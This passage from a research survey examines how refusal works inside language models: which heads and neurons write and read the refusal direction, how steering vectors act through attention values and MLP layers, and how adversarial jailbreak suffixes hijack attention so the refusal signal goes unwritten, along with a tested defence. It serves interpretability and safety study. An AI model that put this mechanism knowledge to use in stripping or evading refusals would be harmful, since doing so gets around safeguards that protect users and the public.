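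Frank screened nine more models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and found candidate heads with necessity scores between 1.0% and 4.7%. Frank did not run knockout tests on these models, so the scores don't show whether later heads depend on the candidates.

### Refusals after removing the gate

In an automated test, Phi refused all 30 harmful requests both before and after Frank removed the gate, which suggests that the gate is not the only trigger. Phi still refused 28 of the requests after an intervention on a band of heads in layer 13, and 18 after an intervention on a mixed group of 26 heads from several layers.

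Frank also collected human labels. Phi produced 720 answers to 120 harmful requests under six conditions, and human raters labelled 33 answers from each. They did not know which condition an answer came from, and two of them agreed on 194 of the 198 labels. The results were:

| Heads targeted in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
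| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| The mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

The single lost refusal is compatible with no effect, since the 95% interval for the gate runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 8. The ten-head result is much clearer, with the refusal rate falling by 76 points (interval 56–87). Of the 15 requests labelled in both this condition and the unaltered model, 11 changed from refusal to non-refusal and none changed the other way.

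The experiment did not include ten random heads for comparison, and raters recorded only whether an answer was a refusal, so some of the loss could come from general damage. Frank chose the labelled subset after generating the answers, but without looking at the text or the labels.

In Phi, the gate can influence later heads without being necessary for refusal. In Gemma, intervening on whole bands of heads also left refusals almost unchanged. For Qwen, where Frank first identified the gate, there is no comparable human-scored test of removing it. The evidence fits a network in which several components respond to harm and feed overlapping sets of later heads. Calling one of these components a "gate" is misleading if it implies that the model cannot refuse without it.

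### What the writing heads take in

A component that responds to a harmful request might be responding to a narrow sign of harm or to a broader moral assessment. Reblitz-Richardson first looked at the inputs of the ten strongest writing heads in OLMo-3 7B. Five attend mainly to the instruction token, the position he also took the harm direction from. The strongest of the ten, head 23 in layer 16, gives that token 73.5% of its attention.

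The content that the ten heads take in is only weakly aligned with the harm direction (cosine similarity of 0.03 to 0.26) and with general moral content, so none of them simply copies the harm direction. The heads may combine several weak signals, or respond to a sign of harm that these directions don't capture.

Reblitz-Richardson then used patching to test what the refusal signal depends on. He wrote pairs of similar requests that call for opposite judgements, such as help with embezzling an employer's funds and help with managing them honestly. Copying activations from one request to the other shifts the residual stream along both the refusal direction and a moral-judgement direction, which separates upcoming approval from disapproval. He measured both shifts at the token where the answer begins.

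The experiment restricts the copied difference to a moral subspace, a small set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral sentences. For example, one sentence describes a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist, and its neutral counterpart describes a driver who waits for a traffic light. If $\delta$ is the difference between the two requests' activations and $P_k$ keeps only its part within the first $k$ moral directions, the transfer coefficient is

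$$R(k) = \frac{\text{shift caused by copying } P_k\delta}{\text{shift caused by copying all of } \delta}.$$

If the full patch shifts the refusal signal by 10 units and a patch along three moral directions shifts it by 2.7, $R(3)$ is 0.27. The patches are nested because each larger set contains the smaller ones. The refusal figures below pool 42 pairs of requests:

| Moral directions included | Transfer to refusal (95% interval) | Transfer to moral judgement |
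|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.66 |

Transfer to moral judgement keeps rising as directions are added to the subspace, while transfer to refusal levels off after three. Patching along the harm direction alone transfers 0.33 to refusal, slightly more than patching along all 16 moral directions. Random directions transfer almost nothing. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow signal of harm rather than the broader content behind moral judgement.

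The harm direction leaves about two-thirds of the refusal effect unexplained. Around 76% of the effect lies outside the 16 moral directions, and the experiment doesn't identify most of that content. Harm is therefore the largest identified input to refusal, but it may not be the only one.

The difference between refusal and judgement is also uncertain. At 16 directions the gap is 0.42, but Reblitz-Richardson gives no confidence interval for it. In a related comparison that uses a moral subspace with three directions, he reports a gap of 0.21 with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so that gap could be zero. He estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs.

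The 42 pairs come from an original set of 23 and a replication with 19. In the replication alone, refusal again transferred less than judgement, but the result was too imprecise to confirm the plateau. Both analyses used the same set of pairs for the judgement figures, so the replication didn't test those figures independently.

Another experiment suggests that judgement and refusal may not be fully separate in OLMo-3. When Reblitz-Richardson erased the moral-judgement direction at layer 16, the model refused 74 of 100 harmful requests, up from 62. All 12 changes were towards refusal, and erasing random directions changed no answers. The judgement direction might influence refusal, or it might overlap with something else that does.

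### A broader input in Llama

The same method gave a different result in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 12, patches within the moral subspace transferred 0.85 to refusal and 0.79 to judgement, while the harm direction alone transferred 0.59 to refusal. Broad moral content therefore seems to affect refusal in Llama about as much as it affects judgement.

The contrast with OLMo-3 is smaller when both measurements come from the same layer. The OLMo-3 figure of 0.24 comes from layer 16. At layer 12, its transfer was 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, a gap of only 0.10. The comparison between the models is then 0.85 against 0.43, which is still a large difference but rests on small sets of requests.

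Llama's broad input does not appear to be the same as the harm signal. Reblitz-Richardson found that a set of four harm directions covered only about a fifth of the moral content that moved Llama's refusal signal, about as much as four directions for positive and negative sentiment. Erasing Llama's refusal direction also reduced its accuracy on 48 moral questions from 75% to 60%, while erasing random directions left it at about 75%. In OLMo-3, erasing the refusal direction did not reduce accuracy.

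Results from two other models don't show a single pattern. In Qwen 2.5 7B, refusal transfer was 0.54, which was higher than the 0.38 for harm alone but lower than judgement by 0.12. With only 19 pairs, the interval for the gap between refusal and judgement runs from −0.04 to 0.25. In GPT-OSS 20B, the refusal direction during reasoning aligns more with harm than with other moral content, but Reblitz-Richardson did no patching in that model, so the evidence is only correlational.

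In both Llama and Sarvam-30B, recognising harm seems to influence refusal mainly before or around the middle of the network, well before refusal words dominate the output. In Llama, replacing harmful content with harmless content weakened the refusal signal when the patch was applied at layers 8, 12 or 14. At layer 16, halfway through the network, the same replacement had no clear effect (−0.014, interval −0.084 to 0.052), though adding harmful content there still strengthened refusal. Earlier components have probably already written enough of the refusal signal by layer 16 for it to persist when the harmful content is removed. Similarly, in Sarvam-30B, adding the harm direction has much less effect after layers 11 and 12 of 19.

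## Which later components read the direction and turn it into refusal text?

Once the refusal direction is in the residual stream, every later component receives it as part of its input. To find the components whose response matters, Cheng and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, which means they added or subtracted the refusal vector at one layer. The steered and unsteered runs have the same text and the same activations up to that layer, so every later difference comes from the vector. Adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from at most 1% to at least 97%. Subtracting it raised unsafe answers to harmful requests from at most 4% to between 80% and 85%.

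### Tracing the effect through a whole answer

Edge attribution normally scores connections by their effect on a single word, but a refusal is many words long. Cheng and colleagues therefore let the steered model write a complete answer and then fed that answer back in as fixed text. At each position $k$, they compared the word $y_k$ that the steered model ranks highest with the word $y_k^*$ that the unsteered model ranks highest after the same text. The difference in score between these two words is the outcome measure at that position. The final score of a connection from $u$ to $v$ is the average

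$$\mathrm{score}(u,v) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{k \in D} \mathrm{score}_k(u,v), \qquad D = \{k : y_k \neq y_k^*\}.$$

Suppose the steered answer is "I cannot help with that". The most likely first word is "I" with steering and "Sure" without it, so this position is kept. After "I cannot help", the most likely next word is "with" in both cases, so that position is dropped. In Gemma, about 40,000 of 154,000 positions remained.

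The researchers also ran the comparison in reverse, with the unsteered answers as the fixed text. This gave them four sets of answers, two to harmful requests and two to harmless ones. The sets differ greatly in size because refusals are often short. In Llama, about a tenth of the answer positions come from refusals, compared with 42% in Gemma. If every position counts equally, Llama's scores mostly reflect how the model continues a helpful answer. This imbalance may not matter much, because circuits built from just one of the four sets were usually faithful too.

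### Few connections, many components

To recover 85% of the steering effect, the circuits needed about a tenth of the connections after the steering layer:

| Model | Steering layer | Later connections | Connections in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | 8,790 | 900 (10%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 124,441 | 13,500 (11%) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20 | 195,865 | 16,100 (8%) |

In the complement test, the other 90% or so of the connections recovered almost none of the effect.

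Most pairs of later components don't need to be connected in these circuits, but most of the components still contribute directly to the word scores. Gemma has 88 attention heads and 11 MLP layers from the steering layer onwards. With the added vector, that makes 100 possible sources of direct input to the unembedding, which computes the word scores. According to the published shares, the circuit contains about 92 of these 100 connections. The same calculation gives about 81% for Llama and 94% for Qwen.

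Cheng and colleagues then tested whether the circuit depends on how they obtained the vector. In Gemma and Llama, they trained two more vectors at the same layer, one to make example answers with the desired behaviour more likely, and the other to make them more likely than matched answers without it. The three vectors point in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, though they share a small set of important coordinates. Their circuits are still very similar. A larger circuit for one vector contained about 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit for another. Each vector also kept most of its effect when restricted to another vector's circuit.

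Some of this overlap may not be specific to refusal, since *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits for unrelated tasks also share many connections. The three vectors also aren't fully independent, because the training data for the two learned vectors included compliant answers produced by steering with the difference-in-means vector. The learned vectors may therefore use the same circuit partly because they learned to reproduce that vector's effects.

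The researchers studied only one steering layer per model, the one where the difference-in-means vector worked best. Vectors at other layers might act through different circuits.

### What heads copy and where they look

For each model, Cheng and colleagues counted how many of the highest-scoring connections end at each of the five entry points, taking the top 100 in Gemma, 1,000 in Llama and 1,500 in Qwen:

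| Entry point | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention queries | 0% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| Attention keys | 0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Attention values | 16% | 31.9% | 24.0% |
| MLP layers | 50% | 52.8% | 56.0% |
| Unembedding | 34% | 7.8% | 14.2% |

Few of the top connections go to queries and keys, which set the positions an attention head attends to. In Qwen, queries receive only 4.9% of the top connections, even though they receive 65% of all later connections. MLP layers receive 56% of the top connections and 2.3% of all connections.

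These scores are estimates, so the researchers also intervened on each route. To test the QK circuit, they ran the model twice before each new word. They ran it first without steering and stored all its attention weights, then with steering on the same text, using the stored weights in place of the new ones. They froze the value vectors in the same way. In two further tests, they subtracted the refusal vector, scaled to match the normalised stream, from either the input to the value projections or the input to the MLP layers.

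The table shows how many percentage points the success rate of steering fell. In each cell, the first figure is for adding the vector on harmless requests, and the second is for subtracting it on harmful ones.

| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze attention weights | 3 / 6 | 11 / 15 | 5 / 13 | 8.83 |
| Freeze value vectors | 57 / 74 | 96 / 60 | 47 / 50 | 64.00 |
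| Remove direct input to values | 35 / 60 | 86 / 38 | 17 / 46 | 47.00 |
| Remove direct input to MLP layers | 29 / 23 | 50 / 76 | 60 / 33 | 45.17 |

Freezing the attention weights removes about a tenth of the steering effect, while freezing the values removes most of it. The refusal vector therefore acts mainly by changing what attention heads copy.

Freezing the values blocks both the vector and everything that earlier components have written in response to it, whereas the MLP test removes only the vector, so comparing these tests doesn't show that attention matters more than the MLP layers. The comparable figure for values is 47.00, almost the same as the 45.17 for MLP layers, and which is larger varies: adding the vector depends far more on the MLP layers in Qwen but more on the values in Llama. The losses for the two routes also add up to much more than 8.83, so the routes can't simply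 be substitutes for each other, and steering often needs both.

### The steering value vector

Cheng and colleagues calculated what a head copies from the refusal vector. Their derivation extends one by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, which left out normalisation. Suppose the researchers add $\alpha r$ to the stream at every token. If $\rho_j = \mathrm{rms}(x_j + \alpha r)$ is the normalisation divisor at token $j$ and $\gamma$ again holds the learned weights, a head receives

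$$\frac{\gamma \odot x_j}{\rho_j} + \frac{\alpha\,(\gamma \odot r)}{\rho_j}.$$

The head then applies its OV matrix and averages over tokens using its attention weights $a_{ij}$. Since $r$ is the same at every token, it can come out of the sum:

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\frac{\gamma \odot x_j}{\rho_j}\,W_{OV} \;+\; \alpha\, c_i\,(\gamma \odot r)\,W_{OV}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \frac{a_{ij}}{\rho_j}.$$

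The vector $(\gamma \odot r)W_{OV}$ is the head's steering value vector. It depends only on the refusal vector and the model's weights. The text affects only the number $c_i$, which sets how much of that vector the head adds.

The three-number stream from earlier can illustrate this. The refusal vector is $r = (0, 3, 4)$. If $\gamma = (1, 1, 0.5)$, the head's input includes a multiple of $(0, 3, 2)$. Suppose the OV matrix adds the second and third numbers and multiplies the sum by $(0.4, 0, -0.2)$. The steering value vector is then $5 \times (0.4, 0, -0.2) = (2, 0, -1)$. Four invented word vectors, without the final normalisation, give these scores:

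| Word | Word vector | Score from $r$ | Score from the steering value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "forbidden" | (2, 0, −1) | −4 | 5 |
| "cannot" | (1, 0, −1) | −4 | 3 |
| "Sure" | (−1, 0, 1) | 4 | −3 |
| "Tuesday" | (0, 1, 1) | 7 | −1 |

The direction $r$ favours "Tuesday" and "Sure" when it is applied directly to the unembedding, but "forbidden" and "cannot" after it passes through the head. A refusal vector can therefore look meaningless through the logit lens and still lead to refusal words.

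Suppose the head gives 75% of its attention to a token with $\rho = 5$ and 25% to one with $\rho = 4$. With $\alpha = 1$, $c = 0.75/5 + 0.25/4 = 0.2125$. The head then raises the score of "forbidden" by $5 \times 0.2125 = 1.06$ and that of "cannot" by 0.64, and lowers that of "Sure" by 0.64. Swapping the two attention weights increases $c$ to 0.2375, so "forbidden" rises by 1.19, only 12% more than before.

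### Why attention weights matter so little

The example suggests that freezing attention has a small effect partly because of the steering method. The researchers add the same vector at every token, so an attention head picks it up whichever tokens it attends to.

The formula for attention scores points the same way. Without normalisation, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ becomes, up to a constant factor,

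$$(x_i + r)W_{QK}(x_j + r)^{\top} = x_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top} + x_i W_{QK} r^{\top} + r W_{QK} x_j^{\top} + r W_{QK} r^{\top}.$$

The softmax over tokens $j$ depends only on differences between their scores, so the terms $x_i W_{QK} r^{\top}$ and $r W_{QK} r^{\top}$, which are the same for every $j$, cancel. Only $r W_{QK} x_j^{\top}$, the change to the query, can redirect attention. Normalisation makes the cancellation inexact, and in later layers the change in the residual stream is no longer the same at every token.

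Vectors can still control a model by redirecting attention. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied vectors added directly to the queries, which can change only the attention weights. When Luo and colleagues removed the parts of such a vector that aligned with the main differences between keys, steering towards truthful answers largely stopped working. The finding about values therefore applies only to vectors in the residual stream.

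The result of the freezing experiment may not extend to ordinary refusals. In those, the signal is stronger at some tokens than at others, so a head has to attend to the right ones to copy it. The experiment keeps the attention weights that the unsteered model computes for the steered text, so once that text contains "I cannot", heads can attend to those words without help from the vector. This shows that the vector doesn't need to change attention directly, but the usual attention patterns may still be necessary for continuing the refusal.

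### Heads that promote or suppress words of prohibition

Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens to the steering value vectors of the heads with the highest importance scores to get an idea of what each head does with the direction. The clearest example in Gemma is head 1 in layer 16, which promotes words such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety" for all three kinds of vector. In Llama, head 15 in layer 15 promotes "forbidden", "prohibited" and "cannot". In Qwen, head 4 in layer 22 promotes "forbidden", "illegal" and Chinese words for prohibition.

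Other heads are harder to interpret. The top words for head 9 in layer 12 of Llama include "alarming" and "warning" but also "reading" and "partners". Some heads also respond to only some of the vectors. For example, head 6 in layer 25 of Gemma promotes harm-related words for the difference-in-means vector and one of the learned vectors, but its top 100 words for the other learned vector include none. There is no comparison with word lists for random vectors, so the less clear examples could be coincidences.

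Many of the words describe prohibition or harm, and few would begin a refusal. A head that promotes "forbidden" might influence the answer directly, or it might supply a signal that later components turn into "I cannot". The amplifier heads that Frank identified could play a similar role in unsteered runs, but Frank traced them with political prompts.

Adding the refusal vector makes at least one head in Gemma, head 6 in layer 17, suppress words about harm. This head has a strongly negative importance score and its top words are incoherent, but when Cheng and colleagues flipped the sign of its steering value vector, words about harm appeared. In Qwen, head 6 in layer 22 suppresses almost the same words that head 4 in the same layer promotes. The researchers suggest that heads represent several concepts in overlapping directions, so a vector that has the intended effect in one head may have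 the opposite effect in another.

Kompella and Mahajan found similar opposition in unsteered refusals by Sarvam-30B. They multiplied each component's activation by the gradient of the refusal-word score, which estimates the component's total effect. In the last layer, the MLP block scored +9.5 and the attention block scored −8.9, while all other layers were close to zero. When they halved the output of that attention block, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 1 of 35 harmless ones. Editing the heads that seemed most responsible had no clear effect, although most answers in that test ended before the model reached a verdict.

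In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same method found a late MLP block that promotes refusal (+10.2) and an attention layer that opposes it (−10.2). Attention's contribution was near zero when measured only by attribution to output words, so this opposition probably acts through later components. In both models, the refusal text depends on a balance between late components, so it is hard to predict from any one of them.

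### The unexplained MLP layers

The top connections most often end at MLP layers, but Cheng and colleagues did not examine what these layers do with the direction. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) applied edge attribution to several models and categories of harm, and refusal scores were always concentrated on the output matrices of MLP layers, mainly early and late in the network. Weng and colleagues found that late MLP layers do the most to raise the scores of refusal words.

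Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked at individual neurons in Qwen3-4B. They compared harmful requests with versions in which key words were misspelled, and scored each neuron by

$$I_n = (d \cdot w_n)\,\Delta a_n,$$

where $w_n$ is the vector that neuron $n$ adds to the stream, $d$ is the difference between refusal-word and compliance-word vectors, and $\Delta a_n$ is the change in the neuron's activation. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the change and affects the relevant words. The top 50 of the model's 350,208 MLP neurons were all in layers 29 to 35, the last fifth of the network. Of these, 22 push towards refusal words and 28 push towards compliance words when active.

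Knocking out the 50 neurons reduced the gap between refusal and compliance words by 64%, while knocking out 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. When Liu and colleagues patched the neurons' activations from harmful requests into harmless ones, the model refused all six harmless requests they tried.

The neurons seem to control the wording of a refusal more than the choice to refuse. Without them, the model changed the form of its answer on 80% of 520 harmful requests. The most common change, on 57% of requests, was from a stock refusal to a warning that the act is illegal or unethical. Only three answers were harmful, and all three included disclaimers. In a smaller test with short answers, the researchers counted 12 of 14 refusals as changing to compliance. They may have counted warnings without a stock refusal as compliance, which could explain the apparent conflict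 between the two results.

The same intervention reduced the gap by 39% in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B but did not reduce it in Gemma 2 9B, so the role of these neurons varies between models. Liu and colleagues chose the neurons for their response to misspelling and their effect on words, and did not test whether they respond to the refusal direction. Changing only the part of each neuron's input along that direction would show whether these neurons are the missing MLP readers.

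### From harmful-request features to "I" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The clearest account of the steps between recognising harm and writing a refusal comes from an unsteered model, Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for its MLP layers. The substitute consists of 30 million features, units that are each active on few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning. An attribution graph shows how strongly the features active on a given prompt influence one another and the next word.

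In their main example, a user asks for an advertisement that recommends cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Claude's refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers traced the graph back from that word:

1. Features for "bleach", "ammonia" and cleaning activate features for the danger of mixing them.
2. With features that recognise a conversation between a human and an assistant, these activate a group for harmful requests.
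3. The harmful-request group activates features for contexts where the assistant should refuse.
4. Those features activate a group that promotes "I" as the first word of a refusal.

The boundaries between the last three groups are fuzzy. The refusal features also suppress another group, which promotes warnings to the user.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph in the real model by pushing groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values, a stronger change than setting them to zero:

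| Suppressed features | Claude's answer |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing bleach and ammonia | Writes the advertisement but eventually adds a warning |
| Harmful requests | Writes something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Human and assistant conversation | Begins with a warning about mixing the two |

When the researchers suppressed the harmful-request features, the model's knowledge of the danger remained and shaped its answer. Similarly, knocking out late neurons in Qwen3-4B mostly replaced refusals with warnings. In both models, refusal phrases seem to depend on components partly separate from the model's knowledge of harm.

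The chain also appears for harms other than household chemicals. On 200 varied harmful requests, several dozen features repeatedly had a strong influence on refusals. Features for specific harms, such as blackmail and assassination, fed into general harmful-request features, which fed into refusal features deeper in the network. The output vectors of the influential features formed several loose groups, so Lindsey and colleagues suspect that refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier. They did not measure the refusal direction, so it is unclear which of these features write it and which read it.

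Attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. The graphs are also computed with the model's attention patterns held fixed, so they can show what heads pass between features but not why the heads attend to particular tokens.

In two interventions on a different prompt, the result depended on whether the attention patterns could change. The prompt disguised a request for instructions to make a bomb, and Claude began to answer before refusing in its next sentence. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features that mark the start of a new sentence, Claude refused directly if they froze the attention patterns, but continued to comply if the patterns could change. When they instead activated a "make a bomb" feature at a single earlier token, Claude refused immediately, but only if the attention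 patterns could change.

These results contrast with the small effect of freezing attention in the steered models. The reason may be that steering adds the refusal vector at every token, while the "make a bomb" feature was active at only one, so later tokens could use it only if heads attended to that token. Adding the refusal vector at a single token, with and without frozen attention weights, would test this explanation.

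## How do adversarial suffixes keep the direction from being written?

Adversarial suffixes are machine-optimised strings, usually meaningless to a human reader, that are added after a harmful request to make a model comply. Because attention can't draw on later tokens, the harmful words produce the same vectors with or without a suffix. The suffix can affect only the vectors at its own tokens and later ones, including the template tokens.

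### One suffix in a small Qwen model

Arditi and colleagues tested how an adversarial suffix affects the expression of the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refuses and ran each one alone, with an adversarial suffix that works well on this model, and with a random string of the same length as the suffix. For comparison, they ran 128 harmless requests that the model answers.

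"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction in each layer, at the last token before the answer. The similarity was very high for harmful requests alone and dropped to about the level of harmless requests when the adversarial suffix was added. It stayed high when random strings were added instead, so extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

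A lower cosine similarity can mean that the stream contains less of the refusal direction or that it contains more of everything else. To see which components had changed, Arditi and colleagues ranked the model's heads by how much they write along the direction on plain harmful requests and examined the top eight. With the adversarial suffix, these heads wrote far less along the direction than with no suffix or a random one. From the last token, they normally attend to the request, but with the adversarial suffix they attended more to the suffix and less to the request.

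This is the only published experiment that tracks the refusal direction, the heads that write it, and those heads' attention under a suffix attack, and it covers one suffix in one small model. Arditi and colleagues only took measurements. They did not restore the heads' usual attention weights to see whether the refusal direction returned, and they describe the analysis as incomplete.

### Why less attention means a smaller write

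The write of a single head shows why a shift in attention could have this effect. At the last template token, the head's write along the refusal direction is

$$w = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad v_j = \hat r \cdot (x_j W_{OV}), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Here $s_j$ is the head's attention score for token $j$, and $v_j$ is what the head would write if it attended only to that token. The weights $a_j$ sum to one, so more weight on the suffix leaves less for the other tokens.

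Suppose that the harmful words have $v = 10$ and all other parts of the prompt have $v = 0$. The exponentials $e^{s_j}$ add up to 6 for the harmful words and 4 for the rest, so the harmful words receive 60% of the attention and the head writes 6 units. Added text brings its own exponentials to the denominator:

| Added text | Sum of its exponentials | Its $v$ | Attention to harmful words | Write |
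|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| Random string | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial suffix | 30 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Adversarial suffix | 30 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial suffix | 30 | 6 | 0.15 | 6.0 |

The harmful words have the same scores and the same $v$ in every row. In the third row, the head's write falls by three-quarters only because the suffix takes most of the attention. The random string also lowers the write a little, which is why the experiment needed random strings as a control.

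The last row shows that lost attention isn't enough by itself to make a head write less. If the suffix tokens carried a strong signal along the refusal direction, the head could attend to them and still write as much as before. In the Qwen experiment, the eight heads wrote less, so the suffix tokens can't have made up for the loss. But the experiment doesn't show whether the tokens contributed nothing, as in the third row, or worked against refusal, as in the fourth.

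In a real model, the scores $s_j$ can also change, because they depend on a query from the template token, whose vector the suffix may already have altered in earlier layers. The values $v_j$ of the request's tokens can't change, so any loss in what a head copies from the request must come from the attention weights.

Adversarial suffixes probably also reduce the input to MLP layers at the template tokens, since those layers get information about the request only through attention. This could matter a lot because MLP layers also write part of the refusal direction. Nobody has published a measurement of this loss.

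### Blocking the path from suffix to template

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, intervened on the path from a suffix to the template tokens. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, with 741 harmful requests and 1,200 suffixes generated by GCG, a widely used method. A classifier graded the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted grades of at least 0.65 as successful attacks and grades up to 0.35 as failures. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

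In 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers blocked the attention links from the suffix to one later group of tokens at a time, in every layer. Blocking the links to the template tokens almost always made the model refuse, while blocking the links to the answer tokens only occasionally stopped the attack.

The information that passes from the suffix to the template tokens must affect more than the first word of the response. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether an opening such as "Sure" is enough to lead the model into a harmful answer. They made the model begin with "Sure" or with filler text while blocking the links from the suffix to the template tokens, and nearly all the attacks still failed. When they supplied a longer compliant opening, blocking the links still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

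They also ran the reverse test on 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one turned most of the failures into successes. Extending the patch to the first few tokens of the answer raised the share slightly.

In both tests, the attack's main effect is at the template tokens, which supports the account from the small Qwen model. However, neither test separates the effect of losing attention to the request from the effect of what the suffix adds. The knockout acts before the softmax, so blocking attention to the suffix also increases attention to the remaining tokens. In the numerical example, it would raise the harmful words' share from 0.15 back to 0.60. The patch copies the whole attention output, which includes the suffix's contribution and less of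 the request's.

### The dominance score

To measure how much of an attention layer's output comes from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues define a dominance score. Let $y_T$ be what all the heads in a layer copy from a group of tokens $T$ to the last template token, and let $y$ be the layer's total attention output there. The dominance of the group is

$$D_T = \frac{y_T \cdot y}{\|y\|^2}.$$

The scores of all the groups add up to 1. A group can score below 0 if its contribution points against the total, or above 1 if other contributions partly cancel it.

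Ben-Tov and colleagues compared an optimised suffix with a row of punctuation marks on one harmful request. With the optimised suffix, the request's dominance faded from about layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. They then averaged dominance scores over the upper half of the network for 30 harmful requests and several kinds of added text, including historical facts, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. The optimised suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other kind. When the optimised suffixes succeeded, the request's dominance was very low. The researchers call this pattern "hijacking".

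A suffix can dominate the attention output without reducing the write along the refusal direction, and it can cancel the write without dominating. An attention output of just two numbers shows both cases. The second number is the write along the refusal direction, and the request always contributes (1, 2):

| Suffix contributes | Total output | Suffix dominance | Refusal write |
|---|---|---|---|
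| Nothing | (1, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| (6, 0) | (7, 2) | 0.79 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the suffix contributes 79% of the output by this measure but does not change the refusal write. In the third row, the suffix removes the entire write, yet its dominance is 0.

Gemma 2, like OLMo-3, normalises each attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which brings the two measures closer together. If the model divides each total in the table by its length, the refusal write is $2/\sqrt{5} = 0.89$ in the first row and $2/\sqrt{53} = 0.27$ in the second. A large contribution unrelated to refusal would then shrink the refusal write by more than two-thirds. In Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't normalise its attention outputs, the write itself would stay the same.

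### Dominance and how widely a suffix works

Suffixes with higher dominance tend to work on more requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated the average dominance of each of 350 suffixes in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared it with the share of harmful requests on which the suffix succeeded. The rank correlation was highest in layers 18 to 21 and reached 0.55 in layer 20 (95% interval 0.47–0.62). The first and last layers showed no correlation. Results were similar in Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

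The relationship also held among only the prompts that the model refused, so high dominance is not just a by-product of a compliant answer. The model refused some prompts even when the suffix had high dominance, so dominance doesn't guarantee success.

The correlation with attention in layers 18 to 21 does not easily explain how the suffix keeps the direction from being written. Cheng and colleagues took their refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B from layer 15, and Siu and colleagues took theirs from layer 13, so attention in the later layers cannot change either one. The request begins to fade earlier, at about layer 7, which could reduce how much is written to these directions, but the evidence for that timing comes from a single example. In the later layers, the suffix may instead interfere with heads that read the refusal signal, or with further writing to it.

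Ben-Tov and colleagues obtained a similar correlation when they measured the suffix's contribution along a fixed direction, the average difference between successful and failed attacks. This comes closer to measuring the refusal direction, but a direction that separates successful from failed attacks can differ from one that separates harmful from harmless requests. They acknowledge that their work does not establish which directions the suffix amplifies or what MLP layers do.

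### Suppressing the strongest contributions

If suffixes work by dominating the attention output, weakening their contributions should restore refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this as a defence. While the model answers, the defence takes the contributions that attention heads copy from the user's message to the template tokens, and reduces the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. This requires no retraining and no information about whether a prompt contains a suffix or where the suffix starts.

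The researchers tested the defence on 1,500 attack prompts per model. They measured its cost with AlpacaEval, which rates answers to ordinary instructions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

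Attack success fell by more than half in every model, while scores on both tests dropped by about 2 percentage points or less. Nearly a quarter of the attacks still worked on Llama. The suffixes came from attacks on the undefended models, so these results don't show how well the defence would work against suffixes made with the defence in place.

Unlike the knockout, the defence acts after the softmax, so the attention it takes from the suffix doesn't return to the harmful words in the same layer. In the numerical example, if the suffix tokens had $v = 0$, the head would still write only 1.5 units. The return of refusals therefore suggests that suffixes work partly through what the heads copy from them, as well as by drawing attention away from the request.

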